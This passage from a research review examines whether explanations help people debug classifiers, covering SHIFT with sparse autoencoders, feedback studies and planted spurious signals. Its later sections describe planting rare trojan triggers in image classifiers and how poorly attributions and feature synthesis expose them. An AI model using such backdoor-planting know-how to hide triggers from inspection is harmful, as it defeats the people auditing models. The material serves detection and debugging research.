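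Neither experiment tested whether people can discover a bias by themselves. The researchers had already identified the bug, and they firmly instructed the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either category. The workers helped to locate the bug inside the network.

### Finer features for the same biographies

FIND acknowledges that a feature can respond to several patterns, and suggests combining its method with representations that keep the patterns apart. It also warns that the work grows with the size of the model. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 features just before its last layer, compared with 30 in FIND's networks.

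In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to separate the patterns. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, where each feature tends to respond to one recognizable concept. Their debugging method, SHIFT, first estimates how much zeroing each feature would change the classifier's error on its training examples, and selects the features with the largest effects. A person then looks at the texts that most activate each selected feature and the words it makes more or less likely. SHIFT sets the features the person considers irrelevant to zero, and a developer can retrain the classifier afterwards.

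The test used biographies of professors and nurses from the same source as FIND's surgeons and nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, had an overall accuracy of 61.9% and a worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination of gender and profession it handled worst) of 24.4%. SHIFT selected 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Removing those 55 raised overall accuracy to 88.5% and worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. Retraining on the same biased biographies then raised them to 93.1% and 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0% and 91.9%.

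The form of the explanation made a large difference. When Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with individual neurons, they gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. People's judgments also compared well with an automatic method that used the balanced data to select the 55 features with the most influence on gender predictions. Removing those features gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5%, but a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9%.

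SHIFT doesn't need labels for the unwanted signal. Its inventors say that users also don't need to know in advance what the signal is, but the experiment didn't test this, because the judges were the researchers who had built the gender correlation into the data. The researchers also didn't compare SHIFT with a classifier trained on biographies without names and pronouns. The result doesn't show whether SHIFT can find rare bugs, because the gender correlation was present in every example. SHIFT averages each feature's effect over the training examples, so a feature that matters in 0.5% of them will seem unimportant, as a rare word does in an average of attributions.

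### Later tests of SHIFT

SHIFT looks less distinctive in a repeat of the professor and nurse experiment on larger models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared SHIFT with two simpler methods. Concept bottleneck probing lets the classifier use only scores for how closely a text matches a set of concepts. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a small number of autoencoder features. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

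| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

On the smallest model, a person's judgment of the features gave SHIFT a clear advantage. On Gemma-2-9B, the simpler methods did as well on the worst group, although SHIFT with retraining had slightly higher overall accuracy, at 96.0% versus 94.7% and 95.0%. Removing features without retraining worked poorly on both larger models. Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to select features, which takes 107 seconds instead of 908 on the largest model and gives similar accuracy. Someone still has to read through 59 features instead of 71, and the timings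 exclude this work.

Most other follow-up studies have improved or measured the autoencoders, and some no longer involve a person. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT on the biographies with autoencoders specialized for one subject area and improved accuracy on professions by a further 1.7%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a program trains a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize the unwanted attribute, then sets to zero the features that contribute most to the probe's predictions. The score is the fraction of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation that this recovers. Applying the same scale to SHIFT's overall accuracies without retraining gives about 0.86 on Pythia-70M, 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B.

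Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. For most types, the removal scores got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that a large dictionary splits one concept across many features, so removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B, but their advantage didn't appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

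Researchers were still reporting mixed progress on this test in 2026. The training method in *Aligned Training* (2026) beat the standard one at every setting on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it did slightly worse when few features were active at a time and better when many were. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports scores better than or similar to its baseline's.

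All these automatic tests start with labels for the unwanted attribute. So does *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which applies the idea to images and finds the features to remove by comparing training images with and without the spurious correlation. The scores are useful for measuring how cleanly a known bug can be removed from a model, but they don't show whether a person reading the features would have discovered it.

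### Knowing what to clean

Supporters of explanation-based debugging can reply that cleaning is simple only after someone knows what to clean. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues similarly argue that developers can prepare for weaknesses they anticipate, but that some side effects of imperfect data appear only after training.

The history of 20 Newsgroups supports this reply. The scikit-learn page's list of artifacts comes from printing the ten strongest words for each group, which is a global explanation of the classifier. Its recommended cleaning therefore came from a small piece of explanation-based debugging. But this took only a few lines of code and a simple model, and a person could have noticed the headers by opening any post. Since the recommendation is now public, finding the headers in a new experiment that leaves them in can't count as a success.

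Names are a harder case because they remained in FIND after headers and footers were removed, and blanking out every name would also delete useful evidence. The strongest words for the general religion group include "jesus" as well as "sandvik" and "kent", and those for the space group include "nasa". A person looking at an explanation can keep "jesus" and remove "sandvik". The benefit of this selectivity is unknown, because neither experiment compared its results with automatic redaction.

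The reply is weaker for gender bias. Gender is one of the first things a developer would suspect in a classifier of biographies, and the researchers had named it before anyone looked at an explanation. The developer could then add gender-swapped copies of the training texts, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite as a known way to reduce this bias. Explanations may still help locate the bias inside a model, as they did with SHIFT on Pythia-70M.

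The reply is most convincing for phrases like "my 3 year old", which routine cleaning would not remove. Cleaning would also leave "movie" in the film reviews, but disabling that feature and five others improved the scores on music and mixed-product reviews by less than one percentage point.

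## How much feedback improves a model that is already good

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's third criticism is that feedback only slightly improves a model that is already reasonably good. FIND's small gain on clothing reviews fits that pattern, but they instead cite two experiments that Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues reported in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020).

### Two classifiers and the same 20 emails

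In each of the two experiments, 180 Mechanical Turk workers reviewed a naive Bayes classifier that sorted 20 Newsgroups emails into hockey and baseball. The researchers trained the weak classifier on 16 labelled emails and the strong one on 200.

Every worker saw the same 20 emails with the classifier's predictions. Half of the workers also saw highlights on the three words in each email that most influenced the classifier. A third of the workers gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and the rest named the three words they considered most useful for classifying each email and the sport those words indicated.

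After the sessions, the researchers used each worker's feedback to produce a separate updated classifier. They either added the 20 labelled emails to the training data or adjusted the weights of the chosen words, raising them by 20% for the sport the worker had named and lowering them by 20% for the other. The table shows average accuracy on 796 test emails.

| Classifier | Feedback | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
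|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Words | 76.5% | 86.2% | 9.7 | 41% |
| Weak | Labels | 76.5% | 83.6% | 7.1 | 30% |
| Strong | Words | 94.4% | 95.8% | 1.4 | 25% |
| Strong | Labels | 94.4% | 95.1% | 0.7 | 12.5% |

Seeing explanations made almost no difference to these results. In both experiments, the updated classifiers differed by less than 0.2 points between workers who saw highlighted words and workers who didn't. The highlighting did influence which words people chose. With the strong classifier, 52% of the chosen words were among the classifier's top three when people saw highlighting, compared with 40% when they didn't. Explanations of the weak classifier also made people more frustrated and less trusting. The experiments mainly measure the value of feedback, and they provide no evidence that a three-word explanation makes feedback more useful.

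The researchers had also deleted the sender line from every email so the classifiers couldn't learn from email addresses. This removed the kind of obvious artifact that made earlier tests easy. Neither experiment had a particular bug for people to find. The weak classifier's main problem was probably a lack of data, and a worker who knows that "goalie" belongs to hockey can supply information that 16 emails may not contain.

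### Counting errors instead of points

The strong classifier gained about a seventh as much from word feedback as the weak one, but it had only 5.6 points left to gain. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the error rate before feedback. By that measure, word feedback was less than twice as effective on the weak classifier as on the strong one.

If word feedback had also removed 41% of the strong classifier's errors, the gain would have been 2.3 points. The strong classifier gained 8.3 points less than the weaker one, 7.4 of them because it had fewer errors to remove and only 0.9 because feedback removed a smaller share of its errors. For label feedback, having fewer errors to remove accounts for 5.4 points of a 6.4-point difference.

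The strong classifier also received less new information. Twenty labels more than doubled the weak classifier's training data but increased the strong one's by only a tenth. For the same proportional increase, each worker would have had to label 250 emails for the strong classifier. It had misclassified only two of the 20 emails, compared with five for the weak one, so most labels confirmed what it already predicted. About 46% of the words workers chose were also redundant because they were already among the strong classifier's top three for that email, compared with 23% for the weak one.

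Mistakes by the workers can't explain much of the difference. When the researchers asked them for the correct labels, only 1% of the answers in each experiment were wrong, although another 7% or 8% were "not sure". The experiments show that a short session of feedback adds little to a strong classifier's overall accuracy, but we can't tell from them whether a longer session, or one focused on the classifier's mistakes, would add more.

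### How overall accuracy hides the repair of a rare bug

Overall accuracy can make even a perfect repair look minor. Suppose a bug affects 2% of inputs and the model misclassifies half of them. The bug then causes errors on 1% of all inputs, so repairing it can add at most one point to overall accuracy. On the affected inputs, the same repair raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. In general, the largest possible gain in overall accuracy is

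p(1 − a),

where p is the bug's prevalence and a is the model's accuracy on the affected inputs before the repair.

In a test set of 796 emails, such a bug would affect about 16 emails and cause eight errors, so repairing it completely would raise accuracy by about one point. In the experiment with the strong classifier, accuracy after word feedback varied between workers with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Accuracy would therefore hardly distinguish a worker who completely repaired a rare bug from one who happened to choose slightly better words.

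Worst-group accuracy avoids this dilution by counting only the group that the model handles worst. A group that makes up 2% of the data can determine the result as easily as one that makes up half. This is a fairer measure of debugging because the aim is to stop the model from failing on particular inputs, which may be more common in use than in the test data. If those inputs grew from 2% to 20% of the total, the same bug would lower overall accuracy by ten points.

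The two measures can move in opposite directions. If repairing the bug reduces accuracy on the other 98% of inputs by slightly more than one point, overall accuracy falls. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would undo the repair. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Worst-group accuracy requires knowing which inputs belong to which group, so it is useful for measuring the repair of a known bug but not for finding an unknown one. It also requires more data. With 16 affected emails and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points. Reducing that to five points takes 100 affected emails, or about 5,000 emails drawn at random.

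Smith-Renner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the strong classifier's gain of 1.4 points could have come from fixing scattered errors or from fixing one group of emails it had handled badly. Their test emails also came from the same collection as the training emails. A worker who steered the classifier away from an artifact found in both sets could therefore have lowered the measured accuracy while making the classifier more reliable on emails from other sources.

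### Half an hour of explaining or labelling

Feedback takes time that people could spend labelling more examples. Kulesza and colleagues compared the two uses of time on the same pair of newsgroups. Their email program, EluciDebug, lets users label messages and correct the words behind its predictions. Forty people used the full version, and another 37 used a version that allowed only labelling. None had more than introductory programming experience. Everyone started with a classifier trained on ten messages and had 30 minutes to improve it.

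The people with explanations produced better classifiers, with an average F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.77. However, the labelling-only classifier always used ten words, which the program selected. People with the full version added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, ending with about 36.

The researchers then retrained everyone's classifier with all the words in the labelled messages, using only the labels from each group and ignoring users' changes to words. This reversed the order, with the labelling-only group scoring 0.94 and the explanation group 0.87. The labelling-only group had labelled 182 messages on average, while the explanation group had labelled 47. Those 47 labels alone gave a slightly better classifier (0.87) than the earlier one, which used fewer words but included all of its users' corrections (0.85). Much of the benefit of correcting words therefore seems to come from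 compensating for a classifier that could use very few of them.

With explanatory debugging, each label or word change improved F1 about twice as much as each label did in the labelling-only group, which was never ahead after the same number of actions. This would matter where examples are scarce or expensive to label, but the experiment had 1,185 unlabelled messages that people could label quickly.

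The comparison doesn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of word feedback, because the labelling-only group had neither. People who used the full version scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier works. That understanding might help them find a bug even if it doesn't raise average accuracy.

The labelling-only group's result also shows that the later experiments set a modest standard for a "good" model, since one person can apparently produce a model of about that quality in half an hour. Including the ten initial messages, this group's classifiers had learned from about 192 labelled messages and had an F1 score of 0.94. Smith-Renner and colleagues' strong classifier had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate. The results are close, although F1 and accuracy are different measures and EluciDebug's classifiers could use words from the sender line.

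### Corrections that improve only the displayed score

Feedback can also make a model worse, especially when people correct it one piece at a time while watching a noisy score. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve classifiers of film reviews. Each classifier learned from 400 reviews and could use about 6,460 words and phrases. Participants decided whether to keep or remove each of the 56 most informative ones, and the program retrained the classifier after every removal.

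For each word, the screen showed ten review snippets containing it and the classifier's F1 with and without it. These scores came from a development set, 100 reviews reserved for checking progress. After the 56 decisions, average F1 had risen from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fallen from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews that played no part in the decisions. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the edits didn't help than that they did harm.

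The displayed scores were a poor guide. Removing one word out of thousands appeared to change F1 by four or five points on average, but most of that was probably noise, since the development set was small and the classifiers were random forests, which make random choices during training. Participants gave about three times as much weight to a word's ordinary meaning as to the score, but this didn't produce better classifiers either.

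Wu and colleagues then simulated such decisions in 97,200 runs, varying the data, the type of classifier and the rule for accepting a change. With 500 labelled texts for training and development, the edits helped slightly on average. With 1,000 they had no clear effect, and with 5,000 they did slight harm. The standard deviation of the change in F1 also fell from 1.9 points to 0.9 as the data grew. These results support the third criticism more strongly than the email experiments do, because the average benefit disappears instead of just shrinking.

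But the simulated users were editing models with no known bug, and the human participants saw scores and snippets instead of explanations. Most of the words offered were also good evidence of a reviewer's opinion. Deciding whether a film-review classifier should use the word "best" is quite different from noticing that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag. Wu and colleagues suggest treating people's corrections as uncertain evidence instead of commands, and directing people to check the training data and analyze errors.

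In *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 70 healthcare workers had 15 minutes to check a model's training data and improve the model. It predicted diabetes from eight patient variables and started with a test accuracy of 80%. Participants could drop variables, exclude patients with extreme values or apply automatic corrections. One group saw explanations of the data, such as how many values looked abnormal. Another saw explanations of the model, such as which variables mattered most, and a third saw both. Accuracy rose for 16 of the 18 people who saw both kinds and for about half of the 52 who saw only one.

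These improvements are hard to interpret because participants were trying to maximize the same test accuracy that the researchers used to measure improvement. Participants could try many settings and keep the best. If a useless change has an even chance of raising the score, three such changes have an 88% chance of producing at least one apparent improvement.

All three groups could benefit from this, so it doesn't explain why people with both kinds of explanation did better. Dropouts might explain it. The researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for leaving questions or tasks unfinished. If they assigned about 31 people to each group, the group with both kinds of explanation lost about 13, and the others lost about four and six. The people who remained in the group with both kinds may have been unusually persistent.

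The study had no group without explanations, and Bhattacharya and colleagues chose the dataset because it had known faults, including an abnormally large number of zeros. Routine data cleaning might therefore have improved the model as much.

### When the starting model varies

Few studies give people the same task with models of different quality. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) did so with blackjack. The models detected concepts in a picture of the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand, and recommended a move. One model was 98.9% accurate. The other was 81.3% accurate because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. Players could correct a misread concept, and the model then updated its recommendation.

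People's changes raised the weaker model's accuracy or left it about the same, but lowered the stronger model's. This adds only weak support to the third criticism, because 73 of the 84 changes to the stronger model were of a kind that Furby and colleagues interpret as uncertainty or exploration rather than straightforward correction. Many people may have wanted to see how the recommendation would change. Only 23 of the 52 players who could make changes did so, and they didn't play significantly better than the others. Each change affected only one recommendation and didn't retrain the model, so the study doesn't test whether debugging can permanently improve a good model.

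People's impressions are not a reliable measure of how much feedback improves a model. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to correct simulated systems whose accuracy stayed constant. Participants who corrected a system that detected objects in images thought it was getting worse, and those who corrected the outlines of objects rated it as less accurate than those who only marked answers right or wrong. Participants who adjusted the list of relevant words for a system that identified the topic of a text thought it was getting better.

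Smith-Renner and colleagues found a similar misunderstanding with their weak classifier. Among the workers who gave it no feedback, 53% predicted that it would now correctly label an email it had previously mislabeled.

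## Experiments with planted bugs that are visible or hidden, announced or not

The email experiments couldn't measure whether explanations help people find a bug. Researchers who want to measure this usually plant a bug. For example, they might add a hospital's tag to every training X-ray in one category and train a model on the altered images. Because they know what the bug is, they can check whether participants identify it. They can also train a second model on unaltered images to count false alarms, and they control how common and how visible the bug is.

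Planting a bug makes the test less realistic. Researchers can only plant bugs they have thought of, and they have a reason to make those bugs strong, because the experiment fails if the model doesn't learn the bug. Idahl and colleagues discuss this problem in their proposal for a benchmark of text classifiers with planted artifacts. They want each artifact to be "adoptable", meaning that a model will reliably learn it, and natural, meaning that it could occur in real text and is hard to spot by reading examples. To check that a model has learned the artifact, researchers test the model on the original data, where it should do much worse than a model trained on that data.

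These requirements conflict. Idahl and colleagues expect a model to learn an artifact only if it is fairly common and either simpler or much more predictive than the legitimate evidence. The easiest bugs to plant are therefore unlike the rare, subtle ones that critics have in mind. Their "movie" artifact, which appears in just under 3.3% of sentences, is a compromise, but they didn't test whether people can find it.

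### The bugs that attributions revealed

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on bugs in the training data, the model and the inputs it received after training. For the first data bug, they gave every training image a spurious background, with sky behind all the birds and bamboo forest behind all the dogs. The network then classified pictures of only sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

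The attributions did highlight the backgrounds. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the background. They used structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look, with a score of 1 for identical images. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while random maps scored almost zero. The other two methods scored below 0.08, although all 15 did well against a more lenient ideal.

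Attributions were much less useful for the other bugs. For the second data bug, the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures. A mislabeled picture's heat map looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction, did better in a small extra test. Across 50 mislabeled examples, someone working down the ranking would have had to check 11% of the training set on average.

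For the model bug, the researchers replaced some of a trained network's weights with random values. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same heat maps after the upper layers were randomized, so they couldn't reveal the damage. For the input bug, the researchers showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. The heat maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, with the outline of a shirt visible in both, even though the pixel rankings for the two networks were almost unrelated.

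The one bug that attributions clearly revealed was therefore in every image and filled the whole background.

### What 54 people relied on

The same paper reports a study of 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw dog pictures with the model's predictions and attributions, and rated its readiness for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The model with the spurious correlation was trained on pictures in which each of ten breeds always had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, so the signal was again in every training image.

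The table shows median ratings for three of the models. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

| Attribution method | Sound model | Spurious backgrounds | Random training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants relied mainly on the predicted labels instead of the attributions. That was true for models whose predictions were plainly wrong, such as the one trained on random labels. But people don't need an explanation to reject a model that makes errors as obvious as labeling a pug a Saint Bernard.

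The model with spurious backgrounds is a better test of attributions. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so its predictions would have revealed little about the bug. Most participants said its attributions didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, and with two of the three methods, they rated it two points below the sound model. But people who saw Integrated Gradients gave the faulty model a slightly higher average rating than the sound one, 3.05 compared with 2.81.

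The attributions probably influenced some participants, but the study can't show how much because everyone saw them. Participants could also have noticed the odd backgrounds from the pictures alone.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. In each test, they added one of three signals (a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to every training image in one category. The data were 12,282 hand X-rays in five age groups, 5,778 knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and pictures of ten dog breeds. If the categories were similar in size, the signal was in about a fifth of the X-rays and a tenth of the dog pictures.

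To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

P(model predicts category j with the signal | model predicts another category without it),

where j is the category that had the signal in training. They counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and category. The experiments therefore say nothing about models that rely on a signal only moderately.

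They then defined measures of how well an explanation method works in different situations. Let F(x) be the explanation of the faulty model's prediction for image x, N(x) the explanation of the sound model's prediction, and G an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. S is the similarity between two explanations.

- Known spurious signal detection: S(F(x), G), for images with the signal. A high score means that the explanation points to the signal when someone inspects the right image.
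- Cause for concern: S(F(x), N(x)), for images without the signal. A high score means that the faulty model looks normal to someone who has only clean images.
- False alarm: S(N(x), F(x)), for images with the signal. A high score means that the sound model's explanations look like the faulty one's. A variant, S(N(x), G), measures how far the sound model's explanations point to the signal.

For heat maps, S is structural similarity. The paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

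The methods highlighted a known tag fairly well, but they also highlighted it when the model did not use it. The table shows how similar the heat maps were to the ideal map for images with the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
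| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog pictures, the two models scored almost the same, and with plain gradients the sound model scored higher. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. For the blurred background, the methods failed even when the signal was known, with detection scores of 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets.

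The evidence about unknown signals is harder to interpret. In the hand X-rays with the tag, the cause-for-concern score was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. On the paper's own scale, the lower scores mean weak similarity, so with those three methods the faulty model's heat maps on clean images looked different from the sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The scores alone don't establish this, but it may be true, because an engineer who has only the faulty model has nothing to compare its heat maps with, and two sound models may differ just as much.

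This measure also assumes that the engineer sees only clean images. If a fifth of the X-rays have the tag, ten random X-rays will include at least one with the tag about 89% of the time. The assumption is more plausible for a rare signal than for the common ones in this experiment.

The other two kinds of explanation also depended on what the user already suspected. TCAV measures how strongly a category's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between the faulty and sound models. Influence functions returned tagged training images when the test image also had a tag, but the user would have to choose such an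 image and notice what the results had in common.

Automatic concept discovery might remove the need to guess. The researchers tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Telling people about the signal

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, again from 1 to 5. Some saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, and a control group saw only predictions. The table shows the median ratings, with asterisks for results the paper marks as statistically significant.

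| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |

None of the explanations led people who hadn't been told about the signals to conclusively reject the faulty model. Even among people who had been told, only those using TCAV gave the model a median rating below the midpoint. The paper concludes that explanations can confirm a visible signal the user already suspects, but are unreliable for finding one the user doesn't suspect.

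Among people who hadn't been told about the bug, all three types of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. Influence functions lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount, so they only made people more cautious in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model's rating stayed at 4. A reviewer whose confidence drops from 4 to 3 might investigate further, but the experiment didn't allow that.

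The study also gives limited support to the positive half of the conclusion, that explanations can confirm a suspicion. Telling people about the signals lowered the faulty model's median rating only for TCAV, and by one point. The rest of the evidence comes from the similarity scores and statistical tests. The ratings also don't show whether people identified the signal, since someone could reject the model for an unrelated reason. The signal was in every training image of one breed, so the failures don't result from rarity. People who don't recognize a common signal are unlikely to do better with a rare one.

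People can sometimes find a bias without any explanation. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) gives the example of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, whose users noticed that it favored white people. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests how often this might happen in an experiment. It uses pictures of abstract animals with two planted biases, one in the animals' color and one in their rotation. Of thirty people who used a simple technique that showed them examples, 43% identified the color bias and 47% the rotation bias. Every animal has a color and a rotation, so participants had no trouble finding relevant pictures. An explanation method should be credited with a discovery only if it beats rates like these.

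### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the 2022 results in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation. To demonstrate this, they tested the known-signal detection measure on artificial heat maps. An ideal map scored 1.000 and one of pure noise scored 0.965, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one.

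Their alternative replaces the user with a classifier that takes an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty model. For each artifact (a small square, a vertical stripe or random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They added the artifact to images from one category in simple shape-recognition tasks and trained the faulty models to rely on it as much as possible. The artifacts were strong signals in data with few categories, so the results don't apply to rare bugs.

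The researchers trained the classifier on explanations of 70 faulty and 70 sound models, then tested it on new images and the remaining 60 models. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on that test, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the scores, in percent, for two sets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes.

| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
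|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Influential examples | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Concepts | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

Every kind of explanation contained some information about whether the model was faulty. On 3dshapes, the classifier could recognize a faulty model almost perfectly from heat maps of images that had no artifact and came from unrelated categories. People would see nothing suspicious in those heat maps.

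The study had no human participants, so it doesn't answer the objection about human users, and Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the information. It also stretches the meaning of "unknown", because the classifier never receives a description of the artifact but learns from dozens of models that the researchers have already labelled as relying on it. An engineer who could produce such a training set would already know what the bug was. Training the classifier on some artifacts and testing it on different ones would be closer to an engineer's situation.

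The reply makes it less likely that people failed because the explanations contained no evidence of the bug. Explanations may contain evidence that people can't see, so better ways of presenting or analyzing them could help.

### Triggers in a few training images

Experimenters plant frequent signals by choice, since neural networks can also learn from very rare ones. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added patterns to a few training images from one category in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. When the pattern was strong noise spread over the whole image, three altered images were enough for the networks to learn a clear association. Someone checking 60,000 images at random would have to look through about 63% of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three.

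Accuracy on normal test images hardly changed, but accuracy on images with the pattern fell sharply. Small patterns in one place were generally harder to learn than noise over the whole image. These results suggest that the "reasonably common" requirement is too strict, at least for images. A benchmark could include much rarer artifacts if researchers check that the model has learned them.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could find rare planted bugs. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Each trojan was an association between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into an image, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. Four were ordinary objects already in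 the photographs, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". They altered 1 in every 3,000 training images to plant the pasted pictures and the styles, and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 for each ordinary object.

Although the pasted pictures and styles were rare in training, they produced the planted answer 82% to 100% of the time. The ordinary objects produced it 31% to 43% of the time. Casper and colleagues consider the ordinary objects the most realistic of the three, because networks learn similar associations from normal data.

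They first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a pasted trigger and measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's location. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness. This fits the results for the hospital tag, which heat maps highlighted even when the model ignored it. Finding an image with the trigger would therefore not have been enough to identify the bug reliably.

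They then tested feature synthesis, which doesn't need an image containing the trigger. A program generates or searches for image features that push the network toward a chosen answer, and a person examines the results. This avoids the sampling problem because the search depends on how strongly the network responds to a trigger, not on how often the trigger occurs in a dataset.

The researchers surveyed 1,000 people: 100 for each of nine synthesis methods and 100 who saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better than that, but none helped people identify the triggers more than half the time. No method worked for the visual styles. Participants who saw the results of all nine methods did best, although their lead was not statistically significant.

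These bugs were rare, but the researchers told participants that a trigger existed, and it was always among the eight options. The researchers had also directed the synthesis methods at the planted answer. An engineer without this information would have to examine results for all 1,000 categories and decide which associations were suspicious. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than debugging a real model.

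### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have more often extended these experiments than repeated them, and few compare people who know about a signal with people who don't. In their 2025 user study, Enouen and Galhotra explained spurious correlations to participants, using the example of a model that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them. For one of the two models, they also added possibly spurious concepts to the list that the model could use. Participants then marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant. This tests whether people can recognize a bad concept on a list when told to look for one.

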